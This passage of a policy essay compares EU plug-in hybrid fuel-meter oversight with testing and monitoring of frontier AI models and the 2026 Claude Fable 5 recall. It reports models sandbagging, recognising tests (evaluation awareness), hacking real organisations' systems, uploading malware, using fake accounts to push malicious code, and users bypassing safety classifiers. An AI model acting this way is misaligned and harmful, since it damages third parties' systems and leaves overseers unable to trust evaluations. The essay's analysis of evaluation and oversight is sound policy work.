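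The rest of the gap comes largely from how the rules define battery mode. A car is in battery mode when its battery is draining, even if the engine is also running, for instance because the driver is accelerating hard. The cars drove in battery mode with the engine off for only about a quarter of their distance. Plötz and colleagues found that frequent charging reduced average consumption towards 2.8 litres but generally no further. Owners who don't plug in are therefore only partly to blame for the gap.

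### What the fuel meters recorded

Regulators know this because new cars in the EU have had to carry a fuel meter since 2021. The meter records distance, fuel and, for plug-in hybrids, electricity. Carmakers supply the meters but must show that they are accurate, both at approval and in later production checks. Garages and inspection stations read the meters unless the owner refuses, and some cars send the data to the maker wirelessly.

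The first results appeared in the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024), which covered 617,194 cars registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars emitted 21% more carbon dioxide than their official figures indicated. Plug-in hybrids averaged 139.4 grams per kilometre, which was 3.5 times their official 39.6 and only 23% less than the petrol and diesel cars.

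The Commission's sample was small, and three manufacturers supplied about three-quarters of the plug-in hybrids in it, but a later analysis suggests that this had little effect on the result. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, an ICCT report, had data for more than half of the plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 and found that their emissions exceeded the official values by 265%, compared with the Commission's 252%. The excess grew to 401% for plug-in hybrids registered in 2023, while for combustion cars it rose only from 18% to 19%.

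The newest data cover cars registered in 2024. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment, gives an average for 220,000 plug-in hybrids of 145 grams on the road, against 24 in official tests. The group wants tighter rules, but the figures come from meter data published by the European Environment Agency.

The sixfold ratio makes the deterioration look worse than it is. Between the 2021 and 2024 cars, the ratio rose by about 70%, but the gap grew by only about 21%, from 100 grams to 121. Much of the change in the ratio came from the official figure, which fell as batteries got bigger. A car with a longer range got a higher utility factor whether or not its owner charged it more.

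Ordinary cars show a milder version of the same problem. Díaz and colleagues found that, under the EU's previous laboratory test, the amount by which road emissions exceeded laboratory results grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016. Carmakers had years to learn how to do well on a fixed test. The current test, which the EU introduced in 2017, roughly halved the gap, but the gap has been slowly growing again.

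### Feeding the measurements back

The EU did not need a new laboratory test to correct the plug-in figures. It could change one number in the formula for the utility factor:

UF = 1 − exp[−f(x/d)]

Here x is the car's range in battery mode, f is a polynomial with fixed coefficients, and d is a scaling distance. Raising d lowers the assumed share for every car. In 2023 the Commission adopted two increases in d, one from 2025 and another for 2027. The table applies each value of d to a car with a 60 km range, and gives the average excess Plötz and colleagues calculated for the cars in their data.

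| Formula | d | Assumed share at 60 km | Road fuel use above official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | 800 km | 80% | over 300% |
| From 2025 | 2,200 km | 49% | about 100% |
| Planned next step | 4,260 km | 30% | about 40% |
| Plug-in hybrids brought level with combustion cars | about 7,200 km | 19% | about 20% |

In the last row, the utility factor is less than half the share of battery driving that the meters recorded. A factor that low would no longer describe how people drive, because it would also compensate for the fuel that cars burn in battery mode. This is a reasonable way to get the official total right, but it leaves the faulty definition of battery mode in place.

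The next step was due to apply to newly approved models from November 29, 2026. On November 28, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). After that, the Commission plans to update the factor regularly from road data. Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026) reports that the delay would apply retroactively and that member states and the European Parliament may still object. A committee of national representatives is due to vote on December 8, according to the analyst LeRaffl's *Good on Paper* (2026).

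A lot of money depends on the factor, since a carmaker that misses its target pays €95 for each gram over the target, multiplied by the number of new cars it registers. For example, suppose a plug-in hybrid with an 80 km electric range emits 160 grams per kilometre on petrol and, for simplicity, nothing in battery mode. The current formula assumes a 59% share of battery driving, which gives an official figure of 66 grams. The postponed formula assumes 38%, which gives 99 grams. If one in ten of a maker's new cars were like this, the freeze would lower its average by 3.3 grams. A maker that was over its target would save about €315 on every car it registered, including those without a plug.

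The Commission argues that the freeze gives manufacturers time to invest and encourages longer electric ranges, and the German carmakers' association welcomed it. Manufacturers respond to the formula. Transport & Environment's *Still smoking*, published in October, found that longer ranges offset three-quarters of the rise in official emissions that the 2025 revision caused for upgraded models. The group presents this as proof that corrections improve the cars.

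The evidence so far is weaker than that, because the offset is in the official figure, while emissions on the road rose by 5% between the 2023 and 2024 cars. The group itself attributes the rise to heavier, more powerful, longer-range models whose electric motors are too weak, so range alone looks like a poor condition for lenient treatment. Nobody has yet published road data for cars registered since the 2025 revision, which could show whether the revision changed emissions on the road.

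Plötz and colleagues estimated that keeping the EU's 2025 revision but dropping the next one would add about 7 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in Germany by 2045. The actual proposal should add less, since it is temporary and excludes cars with short ranges.

The Commission also has to assess a mechanism that would adjust each manufacturer's average from 2030 if the gap between its official and real emissions grows. Díaz and colleagues think the adjustments could start in 2027. Unusually poor results on the road would then count against the manufacturer responsible, whereas a common utility factor doesn't distinguish between good and bad designs that have the same range.

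### Which AI systems could have a fuel meter

Plug-in hybrids show that regulators can approve a product in advance, measure it in use and revise the approval formula to reflect the measurements, even if politicians then delay the revision. This requires an outcome that can be measured cheaply on every unit. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide whoever is driving, so emissions can be calculated from the fuel used, and nobody has to judge whether an emission took place. Dividing by the distance on the odometer gives emissions per kilometre.

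Driverless cars come closest to meeting this condition. If every operator had to report its mileage as well as its crashes, a regulator could tighten or relax a permit based on the injury rate, though deaths would usually be too rare to guide such decisions.

The performance of hospital software is harder to measure than a car's fuel use. A sepsis alarm can easily log every score it produces, but somebody has to decide which patients had sepsis and when it began, and the measured accuracy of Epic's model depended heavily on how researchers counted. An alarm can also change the outcome used to judge it, whereas reading a fuel meter doesn't change how much fuel the car has burned.

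A general-purpose chatbot mostly fails to meet the condition. The company can count conversations, but it rarely learns what people did with the answers. If someone follows bad medical advice and falls ill, a clinic will record the illness with nothing to connect it to the chatbot. The company could have another model grade a sample of answers. This would be useful, but it would measure the quality of the text, not the harm. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer may not even have the conversations.

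Data from fuel meters also arrives slowly. The first data on cars registered in 2021 came out in 2024, and the corrected formula applied from 2025. That delay is bearable for cars, which stay on the road for many years, but an AI developer may replace a model several times in that period. Wireless reporting, which the EU's new Euro 7 standard requires for new car models, will shorten the delay. AI companies that run their own models could report even faster.

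Collecting data faster would not solve the problem of severe harms. The EU could let millions of plug-in hybrids burn too much fuel while it collected data, because each car did only a little damage and only the average mattered. A regulator can't wait for a reliable average if a model might help someone build a biological weapon.

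## Testing frontier models before release and watching them afterwards

For harms of that kind, most of the useful evidence has to come before release. Developers test their own frontier models. Outside groups such as the research nonprofit METR, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test some of them.

Capability tests check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a beginner through growing a virus. Safeguard tests check whether its refusals and filters hold when people try to get round them. Propensity tests put the model in situations where it could lie, cheat or sabotage its work, and record whether it does.

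### What a result proves

If a model breaks into a practice network, it can break into networks like that one. A failed attempt proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more tries. If a model completes a task in one of every ten tries on average, a test with a single try will miss the ability 90% of the time, but an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A model may also deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging.

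Safeguard and propensity tests can both reveal a problem, but a clean result doesn't rule one out. One dangerous answer from a protected model shows that its safeguards can fail. If a red team finds no way through in two weeks, that shows only that its own effort was not enough, and somebody else may find one a month after release. Similarly, if a model sabotages a task, the test shows that it will do so in that situation, but a clean record may just mean that nobody tried the right situation.

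This is awkward for certification, because a safety certificate needs the negative result, which is always the weaker one.

Testers also often switch off the safeguards to find out what the model itself can do. This is sensible, since an attacker may get past the safeguards, but the result describes the model without safeguards and not the product people will use.

### Rare failures

A typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands of requests, while people send popular models billions a day. When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures from tests this small.

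Their starting point is that a refusal hides information. A model that refuses a request once may still answer it one time in 10,000. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability, p. The method works as follows:

1. Collect, say, 1,000 requests of one kind and estimate p for each, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.
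2. Keep the ten requests with the highest p.
3. Convert each p to the score −log(−log p), and plot it against how rare such a bad request is. The worst of the 1,000 counts as a 1-in-1,000 request and the tenth worst as 1 in 100.
4. Fit a straight line, using a logarithmic scale for rarity, and extend it to 1 in 100,000 or beyond.

The straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. Say the worst request in 100 has a p of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10^−4. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so it loses a third each time:

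10,000 requests: 10^−2.67 ≈ 0.2%

100,000 requests: 10^−1.78 ≈ 1.7%

1,000,000 requests: 10^−1.19 ≈ 6.5%

In the test, the worst request would have succeeded only once in 10,000 tries. The forecast is that a million requests will include one that succeeds about once in 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how bad the worst request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by far more, though mostly when both the forecast and the true probability were tiny. Their method, which fitted a curve to the ten worst requests, underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method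 that fitted a curve to all the requests.

A smaller, more realistic experiment used whole answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed on more than half of tries 75% of the time.

These forecasts improve on counting refusals, but they aren't yet good enough for a certificate. They reach at most a thousand times beyond the test, while real use may be a million times larger. They also come without a margin of error, which Jones and colleagues leave to later work. Extreme value theory, the statistics of records and rare events, gives some reason to expect a straight line, but only for one of the three families of distribution it allows.

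The method also assumes that requests in real use come from the same source as requests in the test, but real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. Developers could make the test more like real use by drawing requests from past conversations or a small trial release, as Jones and colleagues suggest, but attackers could still adapt.

### Consistency

In ordinary tasks, the worry is that a model nearly always succeeds but still fails too often to rely on. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

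The two figures don't conflict. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, but twenty in a row only 54% of the time. An automated process that needs twenty correct answers in a row would fail nearly half the time.

Which figure matters depends on the harm. Someone misusing a model needs only one success, so capability testers should count the best of many tries. A hospital that relies on a model every day needs to know how consistently it is right. The two figures can differ widely. One of the smaller, faster models could solve nearly all of the families when given several tries, but it was consistently right on only 19% of them.

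Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a company that uses a model only for text would see fewer errors.

### What happens when people use the model

Mukundan and colleagues drew on a medical-advice experiment to argue that a chatbot's future conversations may not resemble the test. The experiment's results show where the chatbots' medical knowledge fails to reach users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search. Each participant read a scenario, listed the medical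 conditions that might explain it, and chose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in less than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

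Much of the loss came from incomplete descriptions. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, users began by giving only part of the necessary information. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, but when one did, users included it in their final answers only about half the time. The models could also give inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

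Tests without human participants did not reveal the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same medical conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on a topic where its users scored under 20%. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with those of the real participants.

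The participants were not actually ill, and a person in pain might describe the symptoms more carefully. More importantly, the three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, so the 34.5% figure is weak evidence about today's chatbots. The finding that exam scores did not predict results with users is more likely to hold for newer models, but that has to be tested.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent that leads people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app. Clinicians rated the agent's conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about as safe, and the agent's users more often felt prepared. This suggests that the design around a model can make a difference, but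 the survey came straight after the conversation and did not measure what happened at the appointment. All three groups used AI, so the study can't show whether people would have done as well without it.

The format of a test can change its result. An earlier study reported that ChatGPT underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, based on only four case descriptions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave the same four cases to six newer models in four formats. The share of answers that underestimated the urgency ranged from 17% to 50%, while accuracy over all 60 cases stayed between 79% and 84%. A regulator who set a 20% limit on underestimates could pass or fail the same models by choosing a different format.

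### Novices in a biology laboratory

Testing what a model knows, rather than what people can do with it, can also make it look more dangerous than it is. Frontier models outperform experts on some written biology tests, which raises the fear that they could help an amateur make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with hands-on laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of the time with safety filters off.

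Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The result is compatible with people using AI succeeding at anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, so it does not prove that the models gave no help. The researchers would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Some results also suggested a benefit. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by about 40%, with a range from 26% lower to 2.6 times as high.

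Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes about which genetic sequences and materials to use.

In this case a written test would have overstated the danger. But those models are now well over a year old, and their successors may not make the same mistakes, so the trial can't show that they are safe. The experiment ended in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February. A developer that releases several models a year can't run a trial like this on each one before release, so it would have to argue that an older trial still applies.

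### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do this, but a language model can learn to recognise tests (evaluation awareness) during training without anyone intending it.

According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025. They showed nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

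Li and colleagues measured how well 12 newer models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones, using the questions that worked best for each model. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. If that trend has continued, models released since then are even better at recognising tests.

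Small differences between models' scores mean little, though, because the choice of questions alone could change a score by up to 0.08. Scores also depended on the writing style of whichever model produced the real transcripts, and that model's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation.

The more serious limit is that this measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. It does not show that the model considers the possibility unprompted or acts on it. But other work that Li and colleagues cite makes the concern hard to dismiss. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. When researchers altered the internal signals associated with this awareness in several models, the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

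A made-up example shows what is at stake. Say a model with an AUROC of 0.89 recognises 76% of tests and mistakes 15% of real conversations for tests. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real, and never in the others. The rates are then

in tests: 0.24 × 1% = 0.24%

in use: 0.85 × 1% = 0.85%

The test understates the problem by a factor of 3.5. Running more of the same tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. If the model recognised 99% of tests, the factor would be 85.

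Li and colleagues want developers to report evaluation awareness alongside their safety results, so that readers can judge how far to trust the results. More realistic tests would also help. One approach takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained, even when they replaced more of the conversation.

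A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use because it classifies the test scenario as fake.

### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that some Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents in 2026, during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they worked on that premise, but a misconfiguration in the tests had connected them to the internet.

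OpenAI made the first such disclosure on July 21, when it said that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its records, and on July 30 its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). Horne's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reported that in one of them, a model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before its removal. The search had missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January.

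At a rate of six in 141,006, 1,000 test runs would have had a 96% chance of producing no cases. But the rate is hard to interpret, because the 141,006 includes every run in which internet access seemed possible. The number of runs in which a model was actually online is a more useful denominator.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often a released model would do the same, but they prove that the models could and would do it without safeguards.

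For the owners of those 15 systems, the test amounted to a deployment, so a law requiring approval before sale would have come too late. METR had argued in 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release, partly because developers already use them internally. Drug law deals with a similar problem by giving the FDA a chance to object before a company first tests a drug on people. The equivalent here would be to have someone outside the team check, before the first run, that the test environment is sealed.

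In a separate incident, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models could have been trained better, or they could have recognised the test. More tests of the same kind can't easily settle this, because the models would behave well in a test under either explanation, though their behaviour in real use would differ.

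### Watching released models

Developers can look for misbehaviour in use by searching records of what their models did. After the four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

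Catching all four incidents is only partly reassuring. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would have a 5% chance of catching all four, so this result alone can't rule out a catch rate that low. Anthropic also already knew about the four incidents when it designed the search. And web addresses are easy to search for, whereas politely worded bad medical advice contains nothing that marks it as bad.

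Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasting method to live requests. A developer would track how close the worst requests come to producing a harmful answer and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. This would reduce distribution shift, because the forecasts would be based on real requests.

Outsiders mostly depend on incident reports. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. Its entry on the Claude break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of what Anthropic had announced. Such a monitor helps people track known incidents, but they can't use it to find incidents that companies have kept quiet.

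Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures, whereas reporting is long established in aviation and medicines. A 2025 California law does require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the EU AI Act has reporting duties for the most capable general-purpose models. But where disclosure is voluntary, companies have a reason to say nothing, because documenting a weakness gives material to competitors and to anyone who wants to sue.

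Independent audits of live systems could fill some of the gap. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a developer's own staff can usually examine the model, its training data and its records. Outside auditors whom the developer trusts can usually see some of this, and independent researchers can usually only send the model requests and read its answers. Outsiders depend on the company's own data, as they do for Waymo's mileage.

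Auditors also need an agreed definition of failure. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer of COMPAS replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. "Safe" is even less clearly defined than "fair", so an auditor could easily face a similar dispute over a chatbot.

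Outsiders also can't calculate a rate from incident counts, just as they can't from crash reports when a company doesn't publish its mileage. The developer knows how many conversations there were, but would first have to sort them by subject and publish the totals.

The numerator, the count of harms, is also unreliable when users don't notice the harm. Someone with a brain haemorrhage who is told to lie down in a dark room has no reason to complain about the advice until it is too late. As with Vioxx, investigators might find such harm only by comparing people who use the product with people who don't. Bean and colleagues made this comparison with imaginary patients, but it would be unethical to repeat the experiment on real people with untreated brain haemorrhages.

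For some harms, it would be too late to act after counting incidents. A developer that runs its own model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did for a time with Claude Fable 5, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or a virus that has started to spread. A few years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that the risk is low. If a model had a 5% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, there would be a 77% chance of five years without one.

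### The case for testing anyway

People who work on evaluations accept much of this criticism. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. It also warns that dangerous abilities may go unnoticed because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, METR holds that capability tests before release are no longer sufficient on their own. That is a reason to add other evidence, and METR still tests models.

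One reason to keep testing is that when a test finds a dangerous capability or a failed safeguard, the finding is reliable, and the developer can act on it before the public is exposed. Better tests can also close some of the gaps. Bean and colleagues conclude that developers should test medical chatbots with a varied group of real users before release. The laboratory trial gave a far better idea of the danger from mid-2025 models than a written exam could.

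The strongest reason is that for irreversible harms, testing is often the only chance to learn anything in time, and even a mediocre test can be worth running. Say that 5% of new models have some dangerous ability, and that a test catches 70% of those and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model has the ability after passing is

(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95) = 1.6%

So the test cuts the risk by about two-thirds. If models often recognise the test and hide the ability, so that the test catches only 20% of those that have it, the risk after passing is 4%. The test still has some value to the developer, but a certificate based on it could do more harm than good if customers stopped monitoring the model because of it.

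## Claude Fable 5: tested, released, withdrawn and restored

In June 2026 the US government in effect recalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, three days after its release, then allowed it back on the market less than three weeks later. No federal law provides for approving or recalling AI models, so officials used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. The model had already been through thousands of hours of safety testing, some of it by the government.

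### The executive order of June 2

A week before the release, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer and the government could choose those partners together. In an earlier draft, the access period was reportedly up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

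The benchmark measures what a model can do, and so identifies the models that the government wants to see early. The order does not set a level of safety that those models must reach before release. It also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

That denial was narrower than it looked. Arnold & Porter pointed out that the order doesn't specify what happens to developers who don't take part. The denial also applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under an older statute without contradicting the order, and it did so ten days later.

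### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. One of the most important safeguards is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless.

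The US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Outside researchers in a reward programme also found none in over 1,000 hours of testing, Anthropic said in a launch post quoted by ITPro.

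If such techniques turn up at a steady rate per hour of effort, then by the rule of three, 1,000 hours without one are consistent with a rate of up to 3 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 users who each spent an hour trying would find about 30. Hired testers are more skilled than most users, so the rate among users may be much lower, but the test alone can't show that. Anthropic had said at the launch that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

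According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, the approval was informal and lasted less than a week. The government learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, including those on its own staff, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

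The letter's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The letter relied partly on a 2018 law on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had consistently said that using software remotely is not an export, and that three of its opinions saying so were still on its website. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July a Commerce undersecretary told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

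### Two accounts of one report

Administration officials said the bypass gave users of Fable 5 the full hacking abilities of the restricted model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

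Anthropic described a much smaller problem, saying that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and that less capable models could find the same software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, including its own small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

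Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but its account is the more convincing of the two because it is specific enough that anyone with the Amazon report could check it by running the eight models. The government published no evidence, and had not released its order when lawyers examined the affair in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position within two days.

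The government may have issued the June order because it feared a dangerous bypass or because its relations with Anthropic were already bad, and the public record isn't enough to tell which with confidence. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

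Anthropic's main defence resembles the equivalence argument behind a 510(k) clearance. It is a reasonable argument about added risk, since an attacker who could not use Fable 5 could use one of the other eight models instead, but it can't show that any of the nine models is safe.

The officials could say in their defence that they acted fast. If the bypass had been as serious as they believed, they would have closed it off within days and before any known harm. Vioxx, by contrast, stayed on sale for more than four years after the first large trial showed extra heart attacks. But acting that fast on little evidence also meant that every user lost both models, including organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their networks.

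### How the models came back

On June 26 the Commerce Department let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, which makes sense if the department cared mainly about who its users were. A list of trusted users can replace a filter as long as nobody on the list misuses the model or loses control of an account.

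That letter is the document in this episode closest to a safety certificate. It named a product and its permitted users but not the version, and it gave no failure rate that anyone could later check.

Fable 5 needed a new filter, so Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

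If the classifier blocks 99% of tries, 100 independent tries would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker, and its monitoring might well detect a user who tried 100 times. But the company trained the classifier on this technique, so the 99% figure doesn't show how well it will block new ones.

The new filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, as Anthropic admits. It has not said how many. Suppose that one programming request in 10,000 is part of a real attack, and that the filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others. For each harmful request, it would then stop

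(0.9999 × 0.02) / (0.0001 × 0.99) ≈ 202

harmless ones. Users would still get an answer, because Anthropic passes blocked requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. But a regulator who looked only at the share of attacks blocked would miss this cost entirely, and a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that strong, CAISI's tests can't explain why the government withdrew Fable 5 on June 12 and allowed it on June 30.

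### The model, the filters or the company

The tests and the new classifier might suggest that the government had approved Fable 5's filters. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the underlying model changed. Filters are the part of the product that changes most often, and Anthropic says it will keep updating its classifiers as it learns of new bypasses, so an approval of the June 30 version would soon have been out of date. The Commerce Department has published nothing like the FDA's predetermined change plans for such updates.

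Anthropic's readiness to respond seems to have mattered more. The senior official complained mostly about the company's attitude. The German broadcaster DW reported that when Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited commitments by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

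Judging the company is sensible because people will keep finding bypasses and somebody has to fix them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act openly judges the company, but it also puts the company under a continuing legal duty. Anthropic's promises to the US government are voluntary, and voluntary access can end. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although AISI had tested its earlier models.

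The Cato Institute objected that nobody knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous to release, or what would make it safe enough. It called the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and said that companies that stay out of the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Cato also opposes an FDA for AI, but argues that even the FDA offers more protection, because it has to decide on technical grounds under rules set by Congress.

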